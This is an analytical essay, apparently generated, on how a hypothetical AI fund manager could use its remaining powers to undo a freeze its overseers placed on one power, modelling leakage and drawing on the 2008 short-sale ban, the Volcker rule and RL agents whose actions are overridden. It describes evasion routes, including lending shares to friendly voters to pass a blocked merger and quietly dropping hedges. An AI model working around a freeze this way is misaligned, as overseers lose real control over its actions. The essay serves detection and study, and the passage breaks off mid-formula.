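# How an AI fund manager could work around a frozen power, and how to detect it

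## The fund, its four powers and what it means to freeze one

A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a state owns on behalf of its population. The largest, Norway's, holds about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares. Suppose a country had a far bigger fund that owned most of the economy's productive capital (its factories, networks, buildings and software), mostly through shares in companies. Suppose too that an AI system ran the fund under human overseers. No such fund exists, and no AI system has a comparable role.

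The fund's AI manager has four powers: it trades the fund's assets, votes its shares, lends shares and money, and pays money out (disbursement). A freeze is an order from the overseers that stops one of these powers and leaves the other three running. However, powers over the same property overlap. For example, a shareholder who is barred from voting against a director can still sell, or let it be known that a sale is coming, and the director may leave as a result. Substitution means using a remaining power to reach an end that the frozen power used to serve. There is nothing yet to observe in a fund like this, so we can only reason about how far substitution would go. But human investors work around many kinds of limits, and researchers have tested AI agents under restrictions, so parts of the reasoning can draw on evidence.

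### Norway's fund as a reference point

Norway has paid oil and gas revenue into its Government Pension Fund Global since 1996. The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner (about $2.3 trillion) on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is about $400,000 for each of the country's 5.6 million people. The fund invests in roughly 7,100 companies, as well as in bonds, property and renewable energy. Hindustan Times' *World's largest sovereign wealth fund loses $30 billion in Q3* describes it as the world's largest single investor.

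The Storting, Norway's parliament, passed the act that governs the fund, and it endorses the key choices about risk and return. The Ministry of Finance acts as the fund's owner and writes a mandate that contains a benchmark index (a list of securities and weights to measure the portfolio against) and limits on how far the portfolio may deviate from it. Norges Bank, the central bank, manages the money within those limits, and its Executive Board has delegated the daily work to a unit called Norges Bank Investment Management. The ministry's *Governance framework* justifies this division on the grounds that elected politicians should endorse the decisions that matter most for risk, while operational decisions should be made close to the markets.

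According to the Norwegian Government's *GAPP Principle 6*, the mandate has Norges Bank invest and exercise its ownership rights independently of the ministry. A minister can change the rules but cannot order a particular sale or vote. Withdrawals go into the state budget, which the Storting passes. Norges Bank Investment Management therefore trades, votes and lends, but does not decide who gets paid. The imagined AI manager would hold all four powers, which would give it more ways to replace a missing one than any real fund manager has.

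### How much AI already does

At Norges Bank Investment Management, AI mostly gathers and sorts information. Officials told a seminar in March 2026 that AI systems would eventually make some investment decisions under human supervision, but not yet, because the tools still made errors. The one exception was trading software that analyses when to trade and when to wait, which lowers transaction costs, according to Geo News' *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions* (2026). The fund's head of AI, Stian Kirkeberg, expected to reach a stage where "we just monitor what it does".

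AI tools also screen new shareholdings within 24 hours for links to forced labour, corruption or fraud. cash.ch's *Norwegens Staatsfonds setzt auf KI zur Früherkennung von Investmentrisiken* reported that people check the findings before any decision, and that in several cases the fund sold before the wider market reacted. Use of AI is spreading quickly among the staff. By September, chief executive Nicolai Tangen was saying that 200 of the 700 employees built their own AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task over several steps without a person directing each one. Dagens PS's *Världens största fond spår hårdare tider efter rekordvinst* summarises the interview in which he gave this figure.

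JPMorgan Asset Management, which manages more than $7 trillion, has gone a little further in using AI for voting. In January 2026 it replaced proxy advisers, firms that sell recommendations on how to vote, with an internal AI platform called Proxy IQ for its votes at American companies. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that manages the voting process, analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers. The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors* also reports that portfolio managers use the data to guide their votes. Fortune (2026) wrote that the firm would now rely "solely" on the platform, which makes the system sound more autonomous than it is.

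The same bank has let AI agents run portfolios, but only in simulation. The agents beat the historical results of the standard mix of 60 per cent shares and 40 per cent bonds every time. Shaw (2026) reported in *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried* that the researchers could not rule out that the systems had in effect cheated. Any test on past prices carries this risk, because those prices may have been in a language model's training data. The imagined manager is therefore far from current practice at both firms, though Norges Bank Investment Management has said it is moving in that direction.

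### The four powers

An invented company will help here. It has 100 million shares, and the fund owns 60 million of them.

Trading covers buying and selling shares, bonds, property, and contracts whose value depends on these assets. It changes who owns companies and moves prices, which affect how cheaply a company can raise new money. The main practical limit is liquidity, which is how easily an owner can sell an asset for cash without pushing its price down. Suppose 200,000 of a company's shares change hands on a normal day, and the manager wants to sell 5 million while accounting for no more than a tenth of each day's trade. It can sell 20,000 shares a day, so the sale takes 250 trading days, or about a year. Selling faster will lower the price, and other investors will notice the fall long before the manager has finished.

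Shareholders normally have one vote per share, and they vote to elect the board, approve mergers and, in many countries, express a view on executives' pay. If the manager holds 60 million of a company's 100 million votes, it can decide any question that needs a simple majority, however the others vote. Norway's fund has far less voting power in the companies it invests in. It cast 108,325 votes at 10,873 meetings in 2025, but Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2025* describes it as a minority shareholder that does not dictate operational decisions and works through dialogue with boards.

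The vote goes to whoever holds the share on the record date, which the company sets ahead of the meeting, often by several weeks. An investor who sells the day after the record date can still vote, despite no longer having a stake in the company. Voting shares without bearing the matching economic gain or loss is called empty voting.

Lending is the least familiar of the four powers. In a share loan, the borrower pays a fee and receives the shares along with their votes. The borrower also hands over collateral, which is cash or securities that the lender keeps if the shares are never returned. The lender still gains or loses as the share price moves, because the borrower owes it the same number of shares whatever they are worth. Many borrowers sell the shares at once, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price, and the votes then pass to the buyer. If the manager lends out 20 million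 of the fund's 60 million shares, the fund is left with 40 million votes and loses its majority. To restore it, the manager must recall the shares (demand their return) early enough for them to arrive by the record date. The fund can also lend money, in which case the manager decides which companies and banks get credit and on what terms.

Disbursement is the payment of money to households or to the state. It sets incomes directly, and for people who live on the payments, the date can matter as much as the amount. It also depends on the accounting distinction between unrealised and realised gains. If the fund bought a share at $100 and it is now worth $140, the fund has an unrealised gain of $40, which exists only in its books. Selling the share produces cash and makes the gain a realised one. Losses work the same way. The Norwegian fund lost 278 billion kroner in the third quarter of 2026,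 mainly because rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds, and it did not have to sell any bonds for this to happen. If a fund must pay out a fixed proportion of its realised gains, whoever chooses which shares to sell also influences how much households receive.

### Why stop one power and leave three running

Overseers might have good reason to halt one power quickly. They may suspect a fault in how the manager votes, or want the fund to stay out of a contested takeover while a court hears the case. Stopping the whole manager would itself do damage in a fund that owns most of the economy, though it would be simpler and might be right in a small fund.

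Companies need shareholders' votes because directors' terms run out and auditors need reappointing. Many companies also require a minimum share of the votes to be present before a meeting can decide anything. If that minimum is half and the fund's 60 million shares are not represented, the other owners cannot hold a valid meeting. The overseers therefore have to choose what a power does by default during a freeze, such as abstaining. Households also need their payments. Norway's fund already finances a quarter of the country's public spending, according to MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*, and a fund that owned most productive capital would presumably finance much more.

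Markets also need the largest owner to behave predictably. In September 2026 Tangen and the governor of Norges Bank, Ida Wolden Bache, advised the ministry against capping the fund's holdings in single companies or sectors, and warned about how quickly such a large fund could sell in a crisis, as Observer's *Norway Oil Fund CEO Nicolai Tangen Pushes Back on Tech Caps* (2026) reported. That fund held 1.5 per cent of listed shares. When the owner holds more than half, there may be no buyers large enough to take what it sells, and abruptly halting its trading would itself be a shock.

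So a partial freeze is the order that overseers would most likely reach for. It is also the one that leaves substitution possible.

### Adjustment, approved substitution and a defeated freeze

Taken literally, the definition of substitution can cover even routine housekeeping, because almost anything the manager can achieve with one power, it can achieve a little with another. But the overseers care about whether the manager's new behaviour brings back the effect they wanted to stop.

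Often it does not. Suppose the fund may have at most $10 billion at risk in any one bank, and that it holds $6 billion of a bank's shares and has lent the bank another $4 billion. The share price rises by a third, which takes the total to $12 billion. The manager would normally sell $2 billion of shares, but the overseers have frozen trading because they fear that heavy selling would unsettle a weak market. It hedges instead, which means taking a step that offsets a possible loss elsewhere: it lets $2 billion of the loans run out without renewing them. The fund is back at its limit and no selling has reached the market. This is ordinary adjustment, and a sensible overseer would be glad of it. (If the overseers had frozen trading to keep the manager from putting pressure on banks, the same step would look a good deal worse.)

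In other cases the overseers choose the substitute themselves, as they did in Norway. The fund had sold its shares in Caterpillar over the use of the company's bulldozers in Gaza and the West Bank, and the American government protested. Weeks later, in November 2025, the Storting voted to suspend exclusions on ethical grounds until the country had a new ethical framework. The government denied that fear of upsetting Washington lay behind the move. The ministry's order froze one part of the trading power and specified a substitute. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025) says that an independent Council on Ethics would go on identifying companies, but would pass their names to Norges Bank for dialogue, voting and "potentially divestment within its mandate". Under the ministry's *Interim ethical guidelines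 for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026), the bank may not impose a new exclusion, but may still lift an old one if the Council recommends it.

That last permission, to divest within the mandate, allowed a second way to the same result. Norges Bank Investment Management can sell out of a company it considers a financial risk, and it did so 58 times in 2025. Its *Long-term value* classes such sales as ordinary investment decisions within its risk limits. A manager who wanted to drop a company on ethical grounds could have relabelled the case as a financial one. There is no sign that this happened. MyJoyOnline reported in October 2026 that the Council had sent all its recommendations to the fund's operator during the pause and that no divestments had been made. But a single case in a human organisation that works in public view is weak evidence of what an AI manager would do with a similar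 opening. Active ownership, the approved substitute, may now become the usual first step. According to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), a state committee proposed in October 2026 that Norges Bank should as a rule try active ownership before exclusion, and should itself choose between the two.

A freeze fails when the manager uses another power to bring about a result that the overseers meant to leave to others. At the company with 100 million shares described earlier, the manager favours a merger and would have cast the fund's 60 million votes for it. The overseers want the other owners to decide, so they freeze the voting power and the fund abstains. Of the other 40 million votes, 15 million are for the merger and 25 million against, so it should fail. Before the record date, however, the manager lends 20 million of the fund's shares to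 investors who want the merger, and they vote for it. The merger passes by 35 million votes to 25 million.

Leakage is the share of a freeze's direct effect that substitution cancels. In this example, the freeze took away 60 million votes for the merger and the loans put back 20 million, so leakage measured in votes is one third. Even so, the freeze did not change the outcome of the vote.

The manager could do all this without malice. Suppose its task is to raise the long-run value of the fund's companies, and it has estimated that the merger would do so. The freeze removes one means of bringing about the merger but doesn't change the estimate. When the manager ranks its remaining options by the same criterion, lending to friendly borrowers comes out near the top, and the manager may reach this result without representing the overseers as people to outwit. A human fund manager who believed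 in the merger might do the same and consider it diligence. Experiments are needed to find out whether present AI systems tend to look for such routes. The argument assumes only that the manager keeps its goal after the freeze and that this goal gives no weight to the overseers' reason for the freeze.

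## Why closing one power changes the use of the others

Freezing one power leaves the manager further from its goal. If the goal stays the same, the shortfall gives the manager more reason to use every power it still has. A small model shows how strong this effect can be and when it disappears. The model's numbers are invented, but economists have measured how real investors and banks responded when regulators restricted them.

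### One target and several ways to reach it

Suppose the manager wants the fund's companies to invest an extra $100 billion a year. It can vote for directors who favour investment, buy new shares from companies that expand, or lend to them cheaply. Let y* be the target, xᵢ how heavily the manager uses power i, and gᵢ the extra investment that each unit of use brings about. The outcome is the sum over all the powers:

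y = Σ gᵢxᵢ

The manager dislikes missing the target. It also dislikes the costs of using its powers, such as trades that move prices against the fund. So it chooses the levels of use that make the following total as small as possible:

½m(y* − y)² + ½Σ kᵢxᵢ²

The first term is the penalty for missing the target, and m sets how much a miss matters. The second term adds up the penalties for using each power, and kᵢ sets how large the penalty is for power i. Because the formula squares both the miss and the use of each power, a large miss is much worse than a small one, and each further unit of use adds a larger penalty than the last.

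The manager keeps raising its use of a power until one more unit costs as much as it gains. That unit costs kᵢxᵢ. It also brings the outcome closer to the target by gᵢ, which is worth m(y* − y)gᵢ. Setting the two equal gives

xᵢ = m(y* − y)gᵢ/kᵢ

The manager therefore uses every power in proportion to the same gap, y* − y. If losing the power to vote widens that gap, the manager uses its trading and lending powers more, even if they are unrelated to voting.

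Now let Sᵢ = gᵢ²/kᵢ, which measures how much power i can achieve for its cost, and let S be the sum over all the powers. Multiplying each xᵢ by gᵢ and adding up gives y = mS(y* − y), so

y = y* · mS/(1 + mS)

After a freeze the same formula holds, with S replaced by R, the sum over the powers that are left. The gap grows from y*/(1 + mS) to y*/(1 + mR), and the use of each remaining power rises by the factor

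(1 + mS)/(1 + mR)

Leakage follows from comparing two quantities. The direct effect of the freeze is what the frozen power had been contributing, which is y* · m(S − R)/(1 + mS). Once the manager has adjusted, the outcome has fallen by only 1/(1 + mR) of that amount. Substitution has cancelled the rest:

leakage = mR/(1 + mR)

Suppose m = 1 and S is 8 for voting, 1 for trading and 1 for lending. (Payments to households don't help with this goal, so disbursement counts as zero.) The total, R, is 10, and the manager reaches 10/11 of its target, or $91 billion. Voting contributes $73 billion of this, and trading and lending $9 billion each. The overseers then freeze voting, which reduces R to 2. If the manager changed nothing else, $18 billion would remain. But its best choice is now to use trading and lending 3.7 times as heavily, which brings it to two thirds of the target, or $67 billion.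 Substitution therefore replaces $48 billion of the $73 billion lost to the freeze, a leakage of two thirds.

The costs of trading and lending rise with the square of their use, so they go up about 13 times. If those costs are disturbed share prices and distorted credit, a freeze on voting would mostly affect markets that the overseers had not meant to touch.

The same formulas give quite different results for other freezes and for managers that care more or less about the target:

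| Frozen | m | Outcome before ($bn) | Outcome after ($bn) | Use of each remaining power | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 1 | 91 | 67 | × 3.7 | 67% |
| Trading | 1 | 91 | 90 | × 1.1 | 90% |
| Voting and trading | 1 | 91 | 50 | × 5.5 | 50% |
| Voting | 0.1 | 50 | 17 | × 1.7 | 17% |
| Voting | 10 | 99 | 95 | × 4.8 | 95% |

Leakage depends on the remaining powers, not on the frozen one. Freezing trading alone achieves almost nothing here, because voting is so strong that the manager can make up nearly all of the loss by using it a tenth more. An increase that small would also be hard to notice, so a freeze can leak almost completely with little sign of it. In this model, leakage also equals the share of the target that the manager still reaches, so a manager that can get most of what it wants without the frozen power will undo most of the freeze.

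The manager can keep using its other powers as before only if it lowers its target. In the first example, it would have to cut the target from $100 billion to $27 billion when voting stopped. It might do that if it took the freeze as evidence that its overseers no longer wanted the extra investment, but it would not if it regarded the freeze as the loss of a tool.

### When a freeze shifts nothing

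All of this depends on a target that the manager can fall short of. Suppose instead that each extra billion of investment is worth the same amount b to the manager, however many billions have come before, and that each power has its own separate costs. The manager then makes b·y − ½Σ kᵢxᵢ² as large as possible, and its best choice is

xᵢ = b·gᵢ/kᵢ

This expression contains no terms for the other powers, so when the overseers freeze voting, the manager keeps trading and lending exactly as before. The outcome drops by everything voting contributed, and leakage is zero. The manager behaves this way because losing voting doesn't make the next billion any more valuable to it, not because it is more obedient than the first manager.

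An instruction to make the fund worth as much as possible, with no upper limit, looks closer to this second case, but the manager can still have reason to substitute one power for another. First, each extra billion of investment may bring less benefit than the one before. Losing some investment then makes the next billion more valuable, much as a target does. Second, using one power may make it harder to use another. If shares in a bank and loans to it count towards one limit on the fund's exposure, stopping new loans leaves room for more shares, even when every extra billion brings the same benefit. Economists' standard way of treating such links goes back to Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which models one agent dividing its effort among several tasks.

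The manager's use of its other powers shifts most sharply when its goal is all-or-nothing. In the merger described earlier, the manager had no reason to lend shares to friendly investors while it could vote. The freeze left its side 10 million votes short, so its lending to supporters would jump from nothing to a little over 10 million shares. Leakage would be only about a sixth (10 million of the 60 million frozen votes), but the merger would still pass.

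### Powers that depend on the frozen one

The discussion so far has treated each power separately, but the use of some powers depends on others. For example, recalls of lent shares complement voting. If the overseers freeze voting, most recalls serve no purpose, and the manager should make fewer of them.

A power can also be partly a substitute and partly a complement. Suppose companies listen to the fund as a lender mainly because it also votes on their directors, and without the votes, the same influence through lending costs ten times as much. In the model, kᵢ for lending then rises tenfold and its S falls from 1 to 0.1. When the overseers freeze voting, the wider gap pushes the use of lending up about fivefold, but the higher cost pushes it down tenfold, so the manager lends about half as much as before. Trading rises 5.2-fold instead of 3.7-fold to make up some of the difference. The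 outcome falls to $52 billion and leakage drops from 67 to 47 per cent.

If the cost of lending had risen only fivefold, the two forces would have cancelled and lending would not have changed. An overseer who watched only the lending desk would wrongly conclude that the manager had not reacted to the freeze.

### Short sellers in 2008

On the night of 18 September 2008, as bank shares were collapsing, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) banned short selling (selling borrowed shares) in 797 financial stocks. The ban lasted 14 trading days, and the list grew to nearly 1,000 companies. The ban makes a good test because it was a surprise and closed one way of betting against banks while leaving others open.

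The ban did reduce short selling. *Regulatory Uncertainty and Market Liquidity* (Battalio and Schultz, 2009) cites an estimate that short sales fell from 21.75 to 7.72 per cent of trading in the banned stocks. In comparable stocks, they fell by only about one percentage point. Most of the remaining short sales in the banned stocks probably came from market makers, the dealers who stand ready to buy and sell, because the SEC had exempted them.

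The SEC had not banned short sales of exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share. *Short Selling Equity Exchange Traded Funds and Its Effect on Stock Market* (Karmaziene and Sokolovski, 2022) examined 198 of these funds, using daily records of how many fund shares were on loan from August to October 2008. Shorting did not rise across the funds as a whole, but it did rise in the largest, known as the Spider, which holds the companies in the S&P 500 index. Short sellers had borrowed 13.9 per cent of its shares before the ban. That figure rose by 4.8 percentage points during the ban, adding at least $3.5 billion of new short positions, and fell again when the ban ended.

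About 16 per cent of the Spider consisted of financial companies, so a $100 short position in it was mostly a bet against oil, drug and software companies. A trader could remove the unwanted part by buying $84 worth of the non-financial shares, which left a $16 bet against the banks. If many traders did this, buying pressure in non-financial shares should have risen. Karmaziene and Sokolovski looked at 391 S&P 500 stocks outside the ban and found that it rose in the larger ones. They estimated the additional purchases at roughly $3 billion, close to the $2.9 billion needed to offset the non-financial part of $3.5 billion in short positions.

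Circumvention explains the new short positions in the Spider better than growing pessimism about the whole market does. Investors who had become more pessimistic should also have shorted other stocks and funds more, but short positions in the non-financial companies of the S&P 500 did not increase, and those in a large fund of small-company stocks fell. The purchases also support circumvention, though some of the new positions may have been bets against the whole market.

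Shorting did not rise significantly in the twelve exchange-traded funds that held only financial companies, although they would have been much closer substitutes than the Spider. This was partly because they were more expensive to short. All twelve together were worth $12 billion, against $76 billion for the Spider, and borrowing their shares cost about six times as much. Karmaziene and Sokolovski also point to secrecy. The SEC was taking statements from hedge fund managers under oath and had told dealers not to help customers get round the ban. Shorting a fund of banks would have made the purpose obvious, but investors short the Spider every day to manage risk, which gave brokers "plausible deniability". The secrecy motive is inferred from the pattern of trades. In the model, the chance of being noticed is part of kᵢ, so pressure from a regulator can move substitution to a less visible route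 without stopping it.

A large rise in the use of one route also need not mean large leakage. Sixteen per cent of $3.5 billion is $560 million, a small bet against a sector in which short sales had made up more than a fifth of all trading. Shorting of the Spider rose by a third, but it can't have replaced more than a small part of the short selling the ban had stopped.

### Were options a substitute or a complement?

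Options seemed a more natural way round the ban, but they usually depended on the short selling that the SEC had banned. A put option gives its holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share falls, and a trader who could not short a bank could buy puts on it instead. The seller of the put is usually a dealer who does not want to bet on the bank's survival and so covers the risk by selling the bank's shares short.

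The first version of the ban allowed option dealers to hedge in this way for only one day. Several threatened to stop trading. Early on Monday 22 September the SEC extended the exemption, but barred dealers from shorting a banned stock if they knew the customer was increasing a net bet against the company. Large lenders of shares, including the Californian pension fund CalPERS, had also stopped lending them, which made hedging even harder.

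Options on the banned stocks therefore became more expensive to trade. According to Battalio and Schultz, on the first day of the ban the gap between buying and selling prices for options expiring in December was over $1.20 wider for banned stocks than for comparable ones. They estimate that the wider spreads cost option traders an extra $505 million over the whole ban. They also found almost no short sellers moving into options. The ratio of option trading to share trading was about the same for banned and comparable stocks, and investors on two large exchanges did not open many more positions that would gain from a fall in share prices.

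Grundy, Lim and Verwijmeren (2012), in *Do option markets undo restrictions on short sales?*, found that option volume in banned stocks fell significantly relative to unbanned stocks, and concluded that the ban had in effect restricted options as well. Jiang, Shimizu and Strong (2019), in *When Trading Options is Not the Only Option*, found that trading in single-stock futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a share at a later date, reduced the damage to the options market. This fits the hedging explanation, because a dealer who can sell a future has less need to short the share itself.

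Harris, Namvar and Phillips (2013), in *Price Inflation and Wealth Transfer During the 2008 SEC Short-Sale Ban*, came to the opposite view by looking at prices. If a ban shuts out pessimists, it should raise the prices of the banned stocks, except those with listed options if pessimists can use the options instead. To estimate what prices would have been without the ban, Harris and colleagues used the stocks that the SEC had not banned. They first measured how strongly each stock had responded over the previous year to common influences, such as market-wide movements and news of the government's bank rescue. They then used the unbanned stocks to work out how those influences had moved during the ban, and applied the result to 676 banned stocks.

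Harris and colleagues weighted the stocks by how heavily investors had shorted them beforehand. The 313 banned stocks without options ended the ban 12.8 per cent above their estimated prices, while the 363 with options ended it only 1.8 per cent above. The 12.8 per cent figure, tested alone, falls somewhat short of the usual standard of statistical significance. A stock-by-stock comparison that allowed for company size, ease of trading and volatility gave much stronger support for a difference between the two groups. Harris and colleagues concluded that options had been an effective substitute. To explain the volume figures, they suggested that higher costs may have driven away the usual option traders while short sellers took their place, leaving total volume unchanged.

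That explanation is possible, but the study has no data on who was trading. Later work tends to support their view. Du, Serrano and Vianna (2024), in *Are stock and option trades substitutes or complements?*, found that the relative volume of put options rose significantly in the 13 days after the SEC confirmed the dealers' exemption. *Trading options and CDS on stocks under the short sale ban* (2024) found that banned stocks for which investors had bought many puts relative to call options, which gain when a share rises, did poorly in the following days. This suggests that well-informed pessimists were still using options. *Equity Options During the Shorting Ban of 2008*, which used records of individual trades, concluded that the damage to the options market was probably less severe than people first thought.

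Economists have not settled the dispute, but the two sides are partly measuring different things. Volume shows how much a route was used, while prices show whether the ban had the effect it would have had if no route existed. A modest number of well-informed trades could keep prices close to where they would have been without the ban. Most plausibly, options were a substitute whose cost depended on the frozen activity, like lending in the example above. How far people could use them then depended on a single sentence in the SEC's order, which exempted dealers.

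### Banks that kept their risk

The American banks affected by the Volcker rule are closer to the imagined manager than short sellers are, because each bank was a single organisation with several ways to take risk, while the short sellers were many separate people. The rule, passed in July 2010 as part of the Dodd-Frank Act, stops insured banks from trading for their own profit and limits their stakes in hedge funds and private equity. Banks may still trade for customers and to hedge.

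*Risk Targeting and Policy Illusions*, by Jussi Keppo and Josef Korte, examines what happened after the law passed but before it was binding. It uses quarterly data on all American bank holding companies from 2004 to 2013 to compare banks that had large trading books and large non-bank investments with banks that had little to change. (A bank's trading book holds assets it buys to trade, and its banking book holds mainly loans.) Keppo and Korte found that the affected banks cut their trading books relative to total assets by 2.34 per cent more than the others, but their overall risk did not fall.

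Keppo and Korte's explanation, in an article for VoxEU, is close to the model above. They argued that the rule had not changed how much risk the banks wanted to take, so they kept to their "risk targets" by other means. One of these was to hedge less. If a bank uses trades to protect itself against losses on its loans, trading profits should rise when loan profits fall. At the most affected banks, the two moved together more closely after the law passed, even though the rule expressly exempted hedging. Slides by Chung, Korte and colleagues (2015) report that risk had not moved into the loans, since earnings from banking had become steadier. The later published version adds that the affected banks held riskier assets overall, and finds some evidence that they raised the risk of their trading.

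This form of substitution is easy to overlook because the bank does less hedging. A bank that gives up $2 billion of risky bets and also drops hedges that would have covered $2 billion of losses carries roughly as much risk as before, though its regulator sees a smaller trading book. The fund's manager could do the same by letting a protective measure lapse, and a search for unusual activity would not find it.

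The evidence is limited because the banks were reacting to an announcement, and regulators approved the final text only in December 2013. In *Banks as Regulated Traders*, Falato, Iercosan and Zikes (2021) studied what came next, using confidential Federal Reserve data on the weekly trading profits of 13 banks from January 2013 to June 2017. These banks held about 90 per cent of the sector's trading assets. The researchers estimated how strongly each bank's profits moved with share prices, interest rates, credit risk, currencies and commodities.

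After the final rule, trading profits stopped rising and falling with the stock market. The reduction in exposure was worth up to $13 billion, or about a quarter of the capital that the banks had to hold against trading losses. Between half and two thirds of the effect seems to be due to the duty to report detailed risk figures to regulators. The largest trading banks had to report from June 2014 and smaller banks from April or December 2016, so Falato and colleagues could compare banks that already had to report with banks that did not yet have to.

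Some risk did move. Exposure to credit risk did not fall, and banks that had started reporting became more exposed to changes in the dollar's value. The rule exempted currency trading. But these exposures were much smaller than the earlier exposure to shares, and two common measures of how much a bank would suffer in a general crisis also declined.

The two studies are compatible. Keppo and Korte looked at the risk of the whole bank before the rule took effect, when banks could respond to it by shrinking the item that everybody was watching. Falato and colleagues looked mainly at trading, after regulators had begun to collect figures on the risk itself. If the later result is right, the substitution that followed the rule's announcement did not predict how banks would behave once the rule was binding and they had to report their risk. This is mildly encouraging for a fund's overseers. It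 also suggests that they should measure the outcome they care about, such as influence over a company, as well as use of the frozen power.

### Lending that moved to other banks

The best-known estimate of leakage comes from Britain. Between 1998 and 2007 the Financial Services Authority, then the country's bank regulator, set a separate capital requirement for each bank. This is the minimum ratio of owners' money to assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The requirements averaged 10.8 per cent and ranged from 8 to 23 per cent. They applied to foreign banks' subsidiaries in Britain but not to their branches, which regulators in their home countries supervised.

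Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) used this difference in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*. Their data covered 104 regulated banks, 173 foreign branches and 132 changes to the requirements. The regulator based its decisions mostly on a bank's organisation and internal controls, and hardly at all on how its lending was developing. A change in a bank's requirement therefore had little to do with its borrowers, which makes it possible to separate cause from effect.

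Regulated banks responded to a higher requirement by lending less, and showed no significant tendency to raise more capital. For each foreign branch, Aiyar and colleagues then calculated how much the requirements had changed for regulated banks lending to the same industries. The branches lent more where regulated banks had cut back, which offset about a third of the reduction.

A third is a useful figure for how much a real restriction can leak, but it measures a different kind of leakage from the model's. The banks in the study all kept to their own requirements, and the borrowers they turned away went to competitors. If the overseers froze the fund's lending, private banks might fill part of the gap in the same way, without any action by the manager. Anyone estimating leakage would have to separate this lending from the manager's own workarounds to avoid blaming the manager for what other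 lenders did. Fewer outside lenders would be able to replace the lending of a fund this size than could replace a British bank's.

### From many investors to a single manager

The direction of the effect carries over best to an AI fund manager. Short sellers in 2008 and American banks after 2010 had very different businesses, but in both cases some activity moved towards routes that the rule had left open. The role of complements should carry over too, because it depends on how the activities fit together, not on who carries them out. An option dealer, for example, needs to hedge whether a person or a program does the trading.

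The effect sizes in these studies can't be applied directly to a fund manager. Nobody has measured S for a fund's voting power, and the values 8, 1 and 1 only illustrate the arithmetic. The studies don't supply better values, because none of them measures mR/(1 + mR) for one actor with one goal. The 35 per cent is a rise in the use of one route, the 2.34 per cent is a cut in the restricted activity itself, and the third figure is leakage through competitors.

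A single manager might also replace a frozen power more fully than many separate investors could. In 2008 each investor had to find its own way around the ban, and many had mandates that prohibited derivatives or lacked the systems to trade them. The manager would know what each of its powers could achieve and adjust them together on the day of the freeze, as the model assumes. A large bank is closer to this, but its trading desks and loan officers have separate budgets and bosses.

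The fund's size has the opposite effect, at least on trading. Short sellers could hide $3.5 billion in the Spider because it was the most heavily traded fund in the world. The manager would have no market deep enough to hide its trades, so its kᵢ for trading would be high. Lending shares to a sympathetic borrower doesn't require a deep market, so there is less reason to expect size to limit that route.

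The fear of getting caught is the part of kᵢ that is hardest to transfer from humans to an AI system. Hedge fund managers in 2008 faced questioning under oath, and banks that report to the Federal Reserve face fines and damage to their reputation. Much of the restraint in these studies may come from such pressures. An AI system has no career or savings to lose. It would be deterred from defying the purpose of a freeze only so far as its training had given it a reason to respect that purpose, or so far as it expected detection to lead to further limits on what it could do. This part of kᵢ could be close to zero, or it could be higher than for any human trader if developers had managed to train the system to treat the reason for a freeze as binding. We can't tell which from evidence about banks and short sellers, and tests of AI agents are the only direct source of evidence.

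## Whether AI systems look for another route when one is blocked

### The nearest unblocked strategy

AI safety researchers have long expected capable systems to work around prohibitions, and they call the argument for this "nearest unblocked strategy". If a system ranks its options by how well each serves a goal, and its designers forbid the top option, the system moves to the next best, much as the manager turned from voting to lending in the merger example. The new choice will often be very similar to the forbidden one, because whatever made that option score well probably makes similar options score well too.

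In the usual example, an AI has the goal of making people happy and plans to give them heroin. Its designers penalise giving people heroin, so it plans to give them cocaine. They penalise every known drug, so it looks for a new one. Each penalty works as intended but doesn't change the goal that produced the plan.

The argument rests on three assumptions. First, the system must choose actions for their consequences, or at least search for whatever meets some fixed criterion. A system that votes by copying past votes has no reason to start lending shares when it can no longer vote. Second, the system must have so many options that nobody can list all those that resemble the forbidden one. In noughts and crosses, a designer can forbid the centre square and check that none of the other eight does the same job. Nobody could do that for a fund that trades, lends and pays out across a whole economy.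 Third, the system's goal must give no weight to the designers' reason for forbidding an action.

Some researchers accept the logic but doubt that anyone will build a system it applies to. They think a system that maximises an explicit goal, with exceptions added afterwards, would fail in so many other ways that sensible developers would avoid the design. The objection has some force, because developers train today's language models on human writing and then on feedback, rather than giving them a formula to maximise. But a freeze is itself an exception added afterwards, whatever the system's design, and it leaves the goal unchanged, as in the leakage model.

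### What an agent learns when overseers override it

Whether a system works around a block depends partly on how its developers trained it. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy, which sets how likely it is to take each action in each situation. Textbook models assume that the action the agent picks is the one that happens, but Langlois and Everitt (2021) dropped that assumption in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*.

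In the standard model, an agent in state s takes action a with probability π(a | s), where π is its policy. Langlois and Everitt put another function between the choice and the world:

P_A(a | π, s)

This is the probability that action a actually happens when an agent with policy π is in state s. If nobody interferes, it equals π(a | s). A freeze on voting sets it to zero for every vote and shifts that probability to the default, such as abstaining. The function can depend on the whole policy, so it also covers an overseer who checks how the agent would behave in other states before letting it act.

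An invented example shows how training methods differ. In each training episode, the manager either holds its shares until a company meeting or lends them to investors who agree with it. Lending always earns a reward of 6. Holding earns 10 if the manager then votes and 0 if it abstains. The overseers override the vote in nine episodes out of ten, and the manager cannot tell in advance which ones.

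Reward maximisation compares whole policies by the reward they collect. Evolution strategies, for example, try many variants of a policy and favour the ones that score best. Holding the shares yields a reward of 10 in one episode out of ten, an average of 1 per episode, while lending averages 6. The agent therefore learns to lend, which gets round the freeze.

Q-learning instead estimates a value for each action in each state:

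Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)]

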